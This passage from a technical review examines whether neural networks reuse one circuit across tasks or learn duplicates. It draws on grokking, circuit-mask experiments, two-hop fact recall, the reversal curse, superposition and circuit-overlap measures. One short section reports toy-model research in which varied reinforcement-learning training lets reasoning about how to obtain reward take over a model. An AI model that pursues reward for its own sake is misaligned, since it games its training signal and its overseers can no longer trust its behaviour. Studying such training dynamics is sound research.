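Rohin Shah, who later worked with Varma on the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, disagreed in the comments. In his account, the network memorises the data, moves around more or less at random until it finds the general circuit, and then quickly strengthens it. But he also thought that most networks probably learn by gradual merging. Grokking would be the exception, because in such simple mathematical puzzles there may be nothing useful between memorising the answers and learning the rule.

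One observation counted against Shah's version. In a replication of the original experiment, the error on unseen examples began to fall around step 13,000, while the error on training examples did not begin to fall until around step 23,000. Shah agreed that this was important and that the random-search account had not predicted it.

Shah also proposed testing whether small gradients are all that slows the general circuit down. If they are, raising the learning rate once grokking has begun should speed the circuit up in proportion. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase shortened the grokking phase from about 1,700 steps to 150. In Pope's runs, accuracy on unseen examples never converged after a tenfold increase, but after a fiftyfold increase it converged sooner than at the normal rate. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects,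 Lieberum found no increase that worked. Shah gave up the prediction, and Pope doubted that a speed-up would have favoured either account.

That left the hypothesis without a direct test. Pope suggested tracking how many of a network's outputs each neuron matters for, a number that should rise as general circuits replace narrow ones. Pope conceded that a rise would show that this replacement happens, but not that it happens because general circuits get more reinforcement.

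### Varied training in reinforcement learning

A similar argument applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which training can strengthen either reasoning about how to get reward or behaviours that happen to score well without such reasoning. The more diverse the training, the more likely reward-seeking reasoning is to take over, and with enough diversity it does so even if it is very rare at the start. As in the route-counting argument, the general solution has more chances to be strengthened, because reasoning about reward can raise the score in every environment, while a trick for one environment helps only there.

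*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread against measurements.

But a trait in this framework is a pattern of behaviour, so a model might seek reward through one circuit in programming tasks and another in mathematics tasks, and both would count towards the same trait. The toy model supports the idea that varied training favours broad strategies, but it doesn't show whether a broad strategy uses one set of weights.

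### Whether two finished copies merge

Differences in learning speed explain which circuit forms first. If a network has already learned two copies, the argument for sharing also requires a way for those copies to become one.

In these equations, reuse has the largest advantage when one copy of the circuit is complete and the other has not begun to form. For example, a network might already be able to add numbers when it starts to learn about months, with three weights in a row on each possible path. If it builds a new adder whose weights all start at 0.01, the training signal for the first weight is the error times the other two weights, or 0.0001 times the error. If it instead uses the finished number adder, with a middle weight of 1 and outer weights of 0.01, the signal is 0.01 times the error, which is a hundred times as strong. This assumes that questions about months can reach the number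 adder at all.

This advantage disappears once both adders are complete. The error on both tasks is then close to zero, and because every growth rate is proportional to the error, a new connection from months to the number adder barely grows. The model already answers questions about months correctly, so using the number adder for them would not improve its accuracy.

A commenter on Pope's post compared the situation to metals. Many metals never become a single large crystal, even when that would lower their energy, because the atoms would first have to pass through a higher-energy state. Similarly, a narrow circuit that gives correct answers can't disappear without a loss of accuracy unless something else has already taken over its function.

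Pope replied that networks have so many weights that they rarely get stuck. At almost any point, moving the weights in some direction should weaken the narrow circuit and strengthen the general one, with little effect on the error. The commenter doubted this, because the argument treats the weights as independent, and training makes them depend on each other. For example, a memory chip has millions of connections, and changing any single one makes it worse, even if a coordinated change of many would improve it. It is also unclear how to turn a circuit for one method of multiplication gradually into one for a different method without passing through designs that work less well.

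Pope then suggested that a large network could contain both methods and blend them:

output = *a* × (first method) + (1 − *a*) × (second method).

As *a* goes from 1 to 0, the second method replaces the first and the answer stays correct. Pope admitted that a network was unlikely to develop two multiplication methods at once. The commenter added that changing *a* only removes one method from a network that already has both, and doesn't turn one method into the other.

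The blend requires both duplicate adders to solve the same problem. Both adders already exist, which makes the blend seem more promising, but the number adder can't solve problems about months until the network has built connections that carry months into it and back out. So Pope's path exists only after the tasks can use each other's circuits.

Weight decay could supply the push that the vanished error no longer gives. Take the earlier example in which two separate paths of three weights cost 6 in squared weight, and two paths with a common middle weight cost about 4.76. Let the network move a fraction *f* of the months signal from its own path to the number path, with correct answers at every stage. The lowest possible cost is then

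3(1 − *f*)^(2/3) + 3(1 + *f*)^(2/3).

This falls all the way from *f* = 0 to *f* = 1, so there is no barrier, but it is almost flat at the beginning. Moving the first tenth of the signal lowers it from 6 to 5.99, about half a percent of the total reduction, and moving half the signal achieves only about 14%. The calculation also assumes free gates. Without them, sending the first small part of the month signal through the number adder would also push up number answers, and this new error would outweigh the tiny reduction. There would then be a barrier like the one in the metals, unless the network had already learned to suppress the wrong kind of answer for some other reason.

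Neither Saxe and colleagues nor Pope trained a network that started with two finished copies, so their work doesn't settle the matter. Shenouda and colleagues trained small networks that did end up with shared neurons, but the tasks all had the same inputs, and they applied weight decay from the start.

Informal accounts of larger networks differ on how thoroughly training removes redundancy. *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions* describes a phase in which frequently useful features grow fast and hold back the growth of others, followed by a clean-up of redundant features that is "common but not universal". *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* predicts less clean-up, because once a network has a solution that works reasonably well, refining it is easier than replacing it, even with a simpler one. Training therefore tends to produce combinations of shallow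 circuits.

Even a thorough clean-up might leave duplicate adders in place, because it removes features that the network can do without, and each task can still use only its own adder.

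## The case for duplication as the default

A shared circuit learns faster than separate ones only if every task has access to it. The case for duplication is that networks rarely develop this access by themselves. To use its number adder for a question about months, a network must convert "August" into the adder's code for 8 and deliver it to the right neurons. It must also carry the sum to the weights that name months and keep it away from the weights that print numbers. Csordás and colleagues call this the routing problem.

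The strongest form of the argument is that a route to an existing adder is harder to learn than a second adder. An adder that receives a garbled code for August returns a wrong sum, so training does little to strengthen a half-built route. Meanwhile, random weights already connect the months to their answers, and every example improves those weights a little. Ordinary layers also use the same weights to move information and to transform it, so a route that delivers a number undistorted needs a special structure, which Csordás and colleagues found hard for networks to learn. If the network has spare capacity, a second adder does not reduce accuracy, and once both adders work, there is almost no error left to push training towards merging them.

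If this is right, which weights two tasks share should depend mostly on where their inputs and outputs are, and much less on how similar their computations are.

### Isolating a function with a learned mask

Csordás and colleagues tested this by training a network normally, freezing its weights, and then learning which weights a particular function needs. They gave each weight an on-off switch that started with a probability of about 0.9 of being on. They then trained these probabilities on examples of one function, such as addition, with a penalty that pushed every switch towards off. The weights whose switches ended with a probability above 0.5 of being on formed the function's mask. They set the penalty by raising it until a mask for the full task started to lose accuracy, then lowering it slightly.

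They measure the overlap between masks but rely more on accuracy. A network specialises if the mask for one function fails on another. To test for reuse, they invert the mask, which deletes the weights that one function needs and keeps the rest. If a second function still works, it did not depend on the deleted weights.

In one experiment, a network used the same inputs and outputs for two operations, adding and multiplying two numbers modulo 100. An extra input specified which operation to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between. When a feedforward network, in which signals pass through each layer once, kept only its addition weights, it answered 99% of multiplication questions with the sum. So it had specialised, but only partly, because deleting the addition weights also cut its multiplication accuracy to 69%.

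In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, but a single adder would have been enough for both. The researchers tested feedforward networks, which received one pair of numbers at a time, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that apply the same weights at every time step. The table gives the average accuracy after they deleted the weights for one of the sums, compared with 1% for guessing.

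| Network | Deleted weights | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for *a* + *b* | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for *c* + *d* | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in two sets of weights that compute the same function and do not depend much on each other. The masks do not show whether both sets add by the same method.

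To check that their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues took trained feedforward networks and replaced the input and output weights for one sum with those for the other. The hidden layers then received both pairs in the same form, and the masks for the two sums overlapped almost completely in those layers. One set of hidden weights could therefore have served both sums, although training had not produced that solution.

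However, the experiment's conditions were not the most favorable to sharing. Csordás and colleagues list no weight decay for these networks and trained them for 20,000 steps. Shenouda and colleagues used weight decay and two million steps to train the small networks that ended up with only shared neurons. Each pair of inputs also went with only one output, and according to the theory of Saxe and colleagues, sharing speeds up learning least in this arrangement. So the result shows that networks don't share automatically, even when two tasks are identical, but longer training with weight decay might have led to a different result.

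In a third experiment, new tasks could reuse a finished circuit. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then repeated the task several times with the pixels shuffled differently each time. After each task, they froze the weights it used and reset the others. They also gave each task a new first layer, which could in principle undo the shuffling and pass the image to the existing circuit. According to the speed argument, reuse should have close to its greatest advantage here, yet less than 20% of the weights overlapped while free weights remained. Sharing rose only when a layer ran out of room or when the researchers gave the switches for old weights a much higher initial probability of being on. One reason may be that the free weights restarted at ordinary random sizes, which put a new path at less of a disadvantage than in the earlier calculation, where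 its weights started near zero.

### Tests of systematic generalisation

If networks learn separate weights for each use of a rule, they should have trouble applying the rule to new combinations. Csordás and colleagues examined this with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions ("JUMP JUMP"). In one version, the training examples contain "jump" only by itself and the test examples combine it with other words. Networks usually fail this test, but perhaps only because they have seen too little of "jump".

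To rule that out, the researchers first trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of command, then learned a mask on the restricted examples. If the network used one circuit for "twice" with every verb, the mask should keep that circuit because "walk twice" needs it, and "jump twice" should still work. Instead, accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights leading to JUMP. Similarly, in a transformer trained on five kinds of school mathematics problem, masks learned on easy problems did worse on hard ones that follow the same rules.

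This is weaker evidence for duplication than the two sums, because the missing JUMP weights lead to the network's output. Even if the LSTM had a single circuit for "twice" and a separate route from it to each action, the mask would remove much of the route to JUMP, since the restricted examples hardly use it. The masked networks also did much better than networks trained only on the restricted examples, so some of what they had learned carried over to the missing combinations.

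### Why separable parts do not prove reuse

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for parts of a network that carry out one step of a task, such as repeating an action, which they point out Csordás and colleagues never did. Their results seem more favourable to sharing. In one task, an image classifier sees four pictures, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the classifier has to find the picture that breaks this rule. After training the classifier, they learned one mask for "inside" and another for "touching", then ablated the part of the network each mask picked out, one at a time.

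In most of the networks, ablating the weights for one property harmed judgements about that property more than judgements about the other. The same was true of BERT-Small, a small language model trained on grammatical agreement. Some results were weaker, and three sets did not differ significantly from those of randomly initialised networks. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language model but not in the image classifiers.

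These networks evidently split a task into parts, but each network learned only one rule, and each part had one job in that rule. The rules "inside and touching" and "the right number and touching" were learned by different networks, so no detector for touching could be reused across rules. A single network trained on both rules could contain two touching detectors, each separable from the rest of the network, and still pass all the tests. To look for reuse in that network, a researcher would have to ablate the touching weights found under one rule and check whether the other rule fails too. The architecture imposed the one case of real sharing, because the classifier runs each of the four pictures through the same weights and so uses one detector for all four.

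Studies that find modules by clustering also don't show whether a network duplicates a circuit or shares it. Filan and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, define a module as a set of neurons connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. They found that small image classifiers are often much more modular after training and pruning than random networks with the same distribution of weights, and that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes them more modular still. But a network could have a high modularity score whether it had two separate adders, each in its own cluster, or one shared adder in a single cluster.

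A cluster may not have a function of its own. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman built networks from two densely connected halves and varied the number of connections between them. The halves took on different functions only when those connections were extremely sparse. With even a moderate number, the functions became entangled.

### Facts stored once for each step

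Transformers solve part of the routing problem because they apply the same weights at every position in a text. Csordás and colleagues note that a transformer can use one multiplier for both products in *a* × *b* + *c* × *d* at the same time. It can't reuse one multiplier for *a* × *b* × *c*, because the second multiplication needs the result of the first. By the time that result exists, the signal has passed the multiplier's layer and cannot go back, so a later layer needs its own multiplier.

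Questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" raise this problem for facts. The model has to find Bob's mother before it can look up her boss. If only the early layers store who her boss is, the model can't retrieve that fact when it needs it.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about invented entities and on many two-step combinations of 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared only by themselves. After about 50 times as many training steps as it took to fit the training data, the model answered new combinations of the 95% almost perfectly, but it scored zero on combinations of the 5%, even after two million steps.

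Patching showed that this happens because the layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and the layers above it look up the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers have their own copy of the facts that training used as second steps. Training did not require copies of the other facts there.

Weight decay may have encouraged this duplication. To memorise every two-step answer, the model would have to store 273,600 combinations on top of the 40,000 facts. With two copies of the facts, it stores at most 80,000 items. Stronger weight decay made the model switch to the two-copy solution sooner. So penalising large weights can produce duplicates when the architecture rules out a more compact solution.

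In a second task, the model had to compare two entities, for example by age. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. The same kind of transformer learned to do both lookups in parallel in its lower layers, using one copy of the facts, and it succeeded on facts it had seen only on their own. The model, optimiser and weight decay were the same in both tasks, so the order of the steps is the most likely reason for the second copy in the first task.

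Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by measuring how much models could store. Earlier work had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter, so the amount a model of a given size can learn should show whether it stores each fact once or twice. Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers on facts about up to 250,000 fictional people. When the models had to answer two-step questions immediately, the amount they learned best matched storing each fact twice. When they could first write down the intermediate person's name, it matched storing each fact once, because the written name re-enters the model at the first layer and the same copy can serve both steps.

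The evidence from storage is indirect. On single facts, the main runs reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter, and classifiers trained to read the intermediate person from the activations found no clear difference between models that combined facts and models that memorised answers. But the storage estimates agree with tests of what the models could do. When Johnston and colleagues kept a fact out of one of the two positions during training, the models that answered immediately could not use it in that position.

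### Models that share layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain why training on single facts doesn't prepare a model's upper layers for the second step of a two-step question. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer, and its upper layers only have to turn that answer into a word, for which a nearly linear mapping is enough. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact.

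Training the upper layers further on the facts, in the form in which the second step receives them, improved performance substantially. In effect, this gave those layers the copy they lacked. Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the need for a copy by making the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four. This makes the model a looped transformer, which passes the signal through the same layers more than once.

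The standard model scored near zero when the second fact had appeared only by itself in training. The looped model reached 97% when only the first fact had appeared in combinations, and 84% when neither had. On natural-language facts, a looped version of a Llama-style model reached 74% and 62% in the same two cases. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found that four layers applied twice can succeed where eight separate layers fail, so the improvement comes from sharing weights rather than from depth. But the paper's model that applied its layers four times needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to develop this ability, compared with about 100 to memorise the data.

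This is good evidence of reuse. These facts never appeared as second steps in training, so the model must be answering from what it learned about them as single facts.

But applying the same weights twice is not enough for reuse. The LSTMs that learned two sums applied the same weights at every time step, yet relied on different ones for each sum. Besides sharing weights, the looped transformers represented the intermediate entity similarly whether it was entering the second step or named in the question. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between these two representations on a scale where 1 means the same direction. It was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. Once the result of the first step resembles an ordinary input, the lookup circuit can process it without a special route.

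Looping does not always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a plain looped transformer learned to combine facts but stayed far from perfect, especially on facts that were never combined in training.

Its training data had only two combinations per fact in the combined group, compared with about seven in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. That may explain part of the gap, since Wang and colleagues found that models generalise sooner when this ratio is higher.

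A looped transformer that succeeds on chains of steps longer than any in training has not necessarily repeated the same step on each pass. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) shows that looped transformers can handle such chains by exploiting the structure of the task, without representing every intermediate result.

### Two-step questions in large language models

Large language models are mostly not looped, but they can combine some facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Duplication might explain this difference, because models see a real fact in many contexts during pretraining, which may be enough to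 put a copy where the second step can use it.

Newer models do better at chaining facts without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Anthropic's Opus 4. These scores show that an ordinary transformer can chain facts, but a model that stores copies of facts at several depths could score the same as one that has some way of sharing them across depths.

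The remaining errors could also come from failed recall rather than a missing copy. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, found that frontier models store nearly all the facts they tested but often fail to recall them. This fits the idea that access is the main obstacle, though it doesn't show how many copies a model has.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model may also need a second copy of a fact to recall it in the opposite order from the training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. For example, a model that learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may be unable to name the first woman in space. It gives her name no higher probability than a random one. But the model can reverse the sentence if it is in the prompt.

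So models can have the general ability to reverse a statement without being able to apply it to facts stored in their weights. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures mainly to left-to-right training rather than to a failure to learn how inverse relations work. In routing terms, training builds a path from the name to the description but not from the description to the name.

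Researchers can largely fix the behaviour by hiding words during training and making the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether this makes the model store both directions as one fact. Models trained with two versions of the method correctly answered 86% and 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities. When training never required the models to predict the name, both scored 0%. The models needed training on predicting the name from the description, as one would expect if they store that direction separately.

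The activations also suggested that the models stored a fact and its reverse separately. The two were far apart in the models' MLP layers, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish the step between them from the step between certain other pairs of facts. This evidence is only suggestive. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations at the moment of answering, when the answer to one question is the name and the answer to the other is the description, so some distance is likely even with a single stored fact. They did not ablate one direction to test whether the model could still recall the fact in the other.

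The reversal curse is not a fixed limit of transformers. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing its finetuning data. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) overcomes the curse with a different model design, and improves the results further by adding memory layers that keep concepts apart. Neither result shows whether the two directions share weights, because a model that stored the fact separately for each direction would also answer correctly.

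### Backup heads and spare circuits

In GPT-2 small, three main heads write a name, and eight backup heads can take over from them. All of these heads serve the same task, so the backups are an example of redundancy, not evidence that networks duplicate circuits across tasks. If a second task used the same main heads and backups, the network would have both redundancy and reuse.

Training methods affect how much redundancy a network has. Lepori and colleagues trained their image classifiers without dropout because dropout makes networks better at withstanding ablation.

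Backup circuits could also make a shared circuit look like two separate ones. In the experiment with two sums, the network might have kept computing *c* + *d* because a spare adder took over from a shared one. That is unlikely, because the spare would probably have restored *a* + *b* as well, and accuracy on *a* + *b* collapsed.

In a further test, Csordás and colleagues kept all the input and output weights and deleted only the hidden weights in one sum's mask. Accuracy on both sums stayed at around 90%. The researchers suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the task, but they could not explain why these work only with the extra input and output weights. The network may have computed the damaged sum with the other sum's adder, which would be a limited form of reuse. Deleting the hidden weights for both sums at once would test this.

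## The case that overlap is not evidence of reuse

Evidence for both sharing and duplication depends on how researchers decide which parts of a network belong to a task. If their method picks out parts that every task needs, unrelated tasks will seem to share a circuit. A single circuit can also look like two if the method picks one of several interchangeable sets of parts. Recent experiments on language models show both errors, so a Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets of parts, is weak evidence of sharing or duplication until someone has intervened on the computation.

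### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is one reason to expect overlap without reuse. Suppose a network has two neurons and must keep track of three features from unrelated tasks: "the sum is 14", "the subject is plural" and "the colour is red". The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart:

- sum: (1, 0)
- plural: (−0.5, 0.87)
- red: (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2, which can be negative in many current models. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results.

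If only "plural" is active, the readings are 1 for plural and −0.5 for each of the others. The −0.5 readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. If "plural" and "red" are active together, the neurons hold (−1, 0), and both features read 0.5, half their true strength. If all three features are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0. But if each feature is independently active on 2% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 2% of the inputs on which any feature is active.

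Ablating neuron 2 leaves the sum unaffected but turns both "plural" and "red" into (−0.5, 0), which makes them indistinguishable. Ablating neuron 1 erases the sum and weakens the other two readings to 0.75. Since ablating either neuron harms both "plural" and "red", their circuits contain the same two neurons and have a Jaccard index of 1. Yet no computation the network does for one task helps with the other. Ablating the direction for "plural" separates the tasks more clearly, because it removes that feature completely and only weakens "red" to 0.75, though this is still some damage to an unrelated task.

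When two successive layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between them are in superposition too, which creates unwanted connections. In the example above, "plural" has an effective connection of −0.5 to "red" that serves no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and note that they raise the network's error or at best leave it unchanged.

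Researchers trained a small network twice, from different random starts, to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful connections were clearly positive both times, while the interfering connections in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so a researcher could not separate them by discarding the small ones. Removing connections one at a time and measuring the error would identify the useful ones, but a large model has far too many connections for that. These are preliminary results from very small networks. If they carry over to language models, a researcher who traces circuits from the weights alone will find links between tasks that are only interference.

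Superposition can also produce real reuse. Olah and colleagues describe two features that lie in opposite directions along one dimension and both need to be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Because the weight does the same computation for both features, this meets the definition of reuse, even if the features are unrelated. In most other arrangements, the features only partly share their weights, and it is unclear whether to count one computation or two.

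### Circuits that every task needs

An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block for different reasons. Li and Subramani tested how often this misleads researchers. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, copying a colour from the prompt to answer a multiple-choice question, and the easy and hard parts of a science test. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

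For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 examples. The task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching without running every patch. Both multiply the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by a measure of how sensitive the answer is to that component. EAP-IG gets this measure from gradients averaged over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. RelP gets it by passing credit for the answer back through the layers while keeping the total constant.

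Li and Subramani then measured consistency, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They call this "reuse", but it concerns different examples of one task. They also measured a specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. The table shows the median consistency and the average gap in percentage points.

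| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are stable from one example to the next, but those found with EAP-IG are almost useless for telling tasks apart. Ablating the circuit for a science test hurts performance on addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit does.

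Much of this overlap follows from counting each MLP block as a single component. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 components, and in the Gemma models nearly all of those that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. If all 23 were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 20 of them, so their Jaccard index would be at least 20/26, or about 0.77, whatever the tasks.

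In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the words that mattered for each task. Some of these components may do the same job for every task. That would be reuse, but of something too general to be evidence of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani also allow that models may develop general operations for finding and combining information, and that reusing these could help them generalise.

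They next separated the components that two tasks shared from those exclusive to one. For most tasks, ablating even the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as their own. Ablating those exclusive to addition, however, removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So whole components can sometimes isolate a task, and the method does not inevitably produce the poor result seen for the other five.

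The choice of scoring method affects measured overlap even more than the choice of task. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher who compared one task's EAP-IG circuit with another's RelP circuit could therefore mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the tasks' mechanisms.

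Apart from the two parts of the science test, few of the six tasks have an obvious computation in common, so the study is mainly a test for false alarms. It shows that tasks overlap heavily in the heads and blocks they use even where there is little reason to expect reuse. It does not show that language models lack shared circuits. It is also a less direct challenge to Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who compared only attention heads, because MLP blocks account for most of the overlap that Li and Subramani found.

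Overlap between smaller units doesn't show whether tasks share a computation either. Circuits made of single neurons hardly overlap between tasks, except for the two parts of the science test. But they also vary so much between examples of one task that we would expect little overlap between tasks even if the tasks shared a computation. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tried features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of rarely active features. These features were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

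### Several circuits for one mechanism

Low overlap can mislead because a network often has more than one route for the same signal. Suppose either of two routes is enough to carry a word from an early head to the output. A method that removes connections one at a time can cut the first route because the second still works, but it must then keep the second. On slightly different examples, it may cut the second and keep the first. The two resulting circuits overlap little, even though the model and the task are the same.

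Bayat Makou and colleagues demonstrated this in five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained six words, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training text, plus a mixed control, and extracted a circuit three times for each condition in each model, for a total of 75 circuits.

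The circuits differed between bands and between repeated extractions within a band. But connections found only in one band's circuit helped with words from the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also did not disrupt the copying. The researchers call this mismatch phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look different but do the same computation.

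A test might find no functional difference because it is too weak to detect one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, and the circuit comparison detected the difference. The comparison could still miss specialisation inside a component, for example if an MLP block used separate neurons for common and rare words.

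They also found that tests of function can overstate a circuit's performance. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, even those the discovery method rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A test of whether one task's circuit can do another task may therefore succeed because of connections outside the circuit.

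This weakens Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber's mask comparisons more than their main result. A learned mask may be only one of several sets of weights that would work, so low overlap between two masks could be an accident of the search. But deleting the weights in one sum's mask ruined the network's performance on that sum and left the other nearly intact, which would not happen if the two masks were arbitrary choices among interchangeable weights.

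### Repair between circuits with little overlap

Activations can also be interchangeable between different tasks, even when the tasks' circuits share few neurons. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the item one or two steps forward or back in nine kinds of ordered cycle, including weekdays, months, clock positions and musical notes. On seven of the nine, the model was accurate enough to study, and its activations arranged the items in a circle.

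For each of the seven tasks, the researchers searched one layer for the smallest set of MLP neurons that preserved at least 80% of what the layer's neurons contributed to the right answer. The median Jaccard index across pairs of these sets was 0.122. If overlap measured reuse, this would suggest that the tasks mostly use separate circuits.

They then tried to repair one task with activations from another. While the model answered a question about months, for example, they set the neurons of the weekday circuit to zero, which lowered the model's margin for the right month. They then filled the same neurons with their activations from a weekday question and measured how much of the lost margin came back:

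restoration = (patched margin − ablated margin) / (full margin − ablated margin).

Restoration was 0.651 higher on average across 42 ordered pairs of tasks when the donor question involved the same shift than when it involved a different one (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). So a question about two days later is much better for repairing a question about two months later than one about two days earlier.

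In this test, zeroing neurons from the weekday circuit hurts the month task, even though the circuit found for months leaves most of them out. The search for the smallest sufficient set may have missed neurons that both tasks use, just as pruning can drop one of two working routes. The overlap of 0.122 is therefore weak evidence for duplication. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced several cyclic tasks to one small set of neurons.

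But the repair does not show that both tasks use one adder. Desai and Pendharkar compared the matched donor with three controls, which were donors with the wrong shift, donors from the opposite side of the cycle, and patches to random neurons. The matched donor beat the average of the three by 0.252. Since it beat the wrong-shift donor by 0.651, it must have beaten the other two by only about 0.05 on average. If the patch supplied a finished answer, a donor from the opposite side of the cycle should have supplied a badly wrong one. The patched neurons may instead encode the instruction "two steps forward" in a form that several tasks can use. The tasks would then share an input, but each could still have its own circuit for computing the answer.

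Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model, and only three of the seven circuits stayed above the 80% threshold on new prompts. Desai and Pendharkar also fitted a geometric description of the movement each circuit produced around its circle. The similarity of these movements did not predict which pairs of tasks could repair each other (correlation 0.031), so two tasks can have similar geometry without having compatible circuits.

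### Do neurons have one main job?

A neuron that appeared in two circuits would be better evidence that the tasks share something if most neurons had a single function, but for years many researchers assumed that most did not. A standard example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Anthropic (2023) cited in its work on extracting features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and superposition became the leading explanation for them.

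Cammarata, who helped find the early examples and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this explanation was mostly wrong. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles with one job each. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

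On this account, most neurons that look polysemantic started with one use and later gained related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

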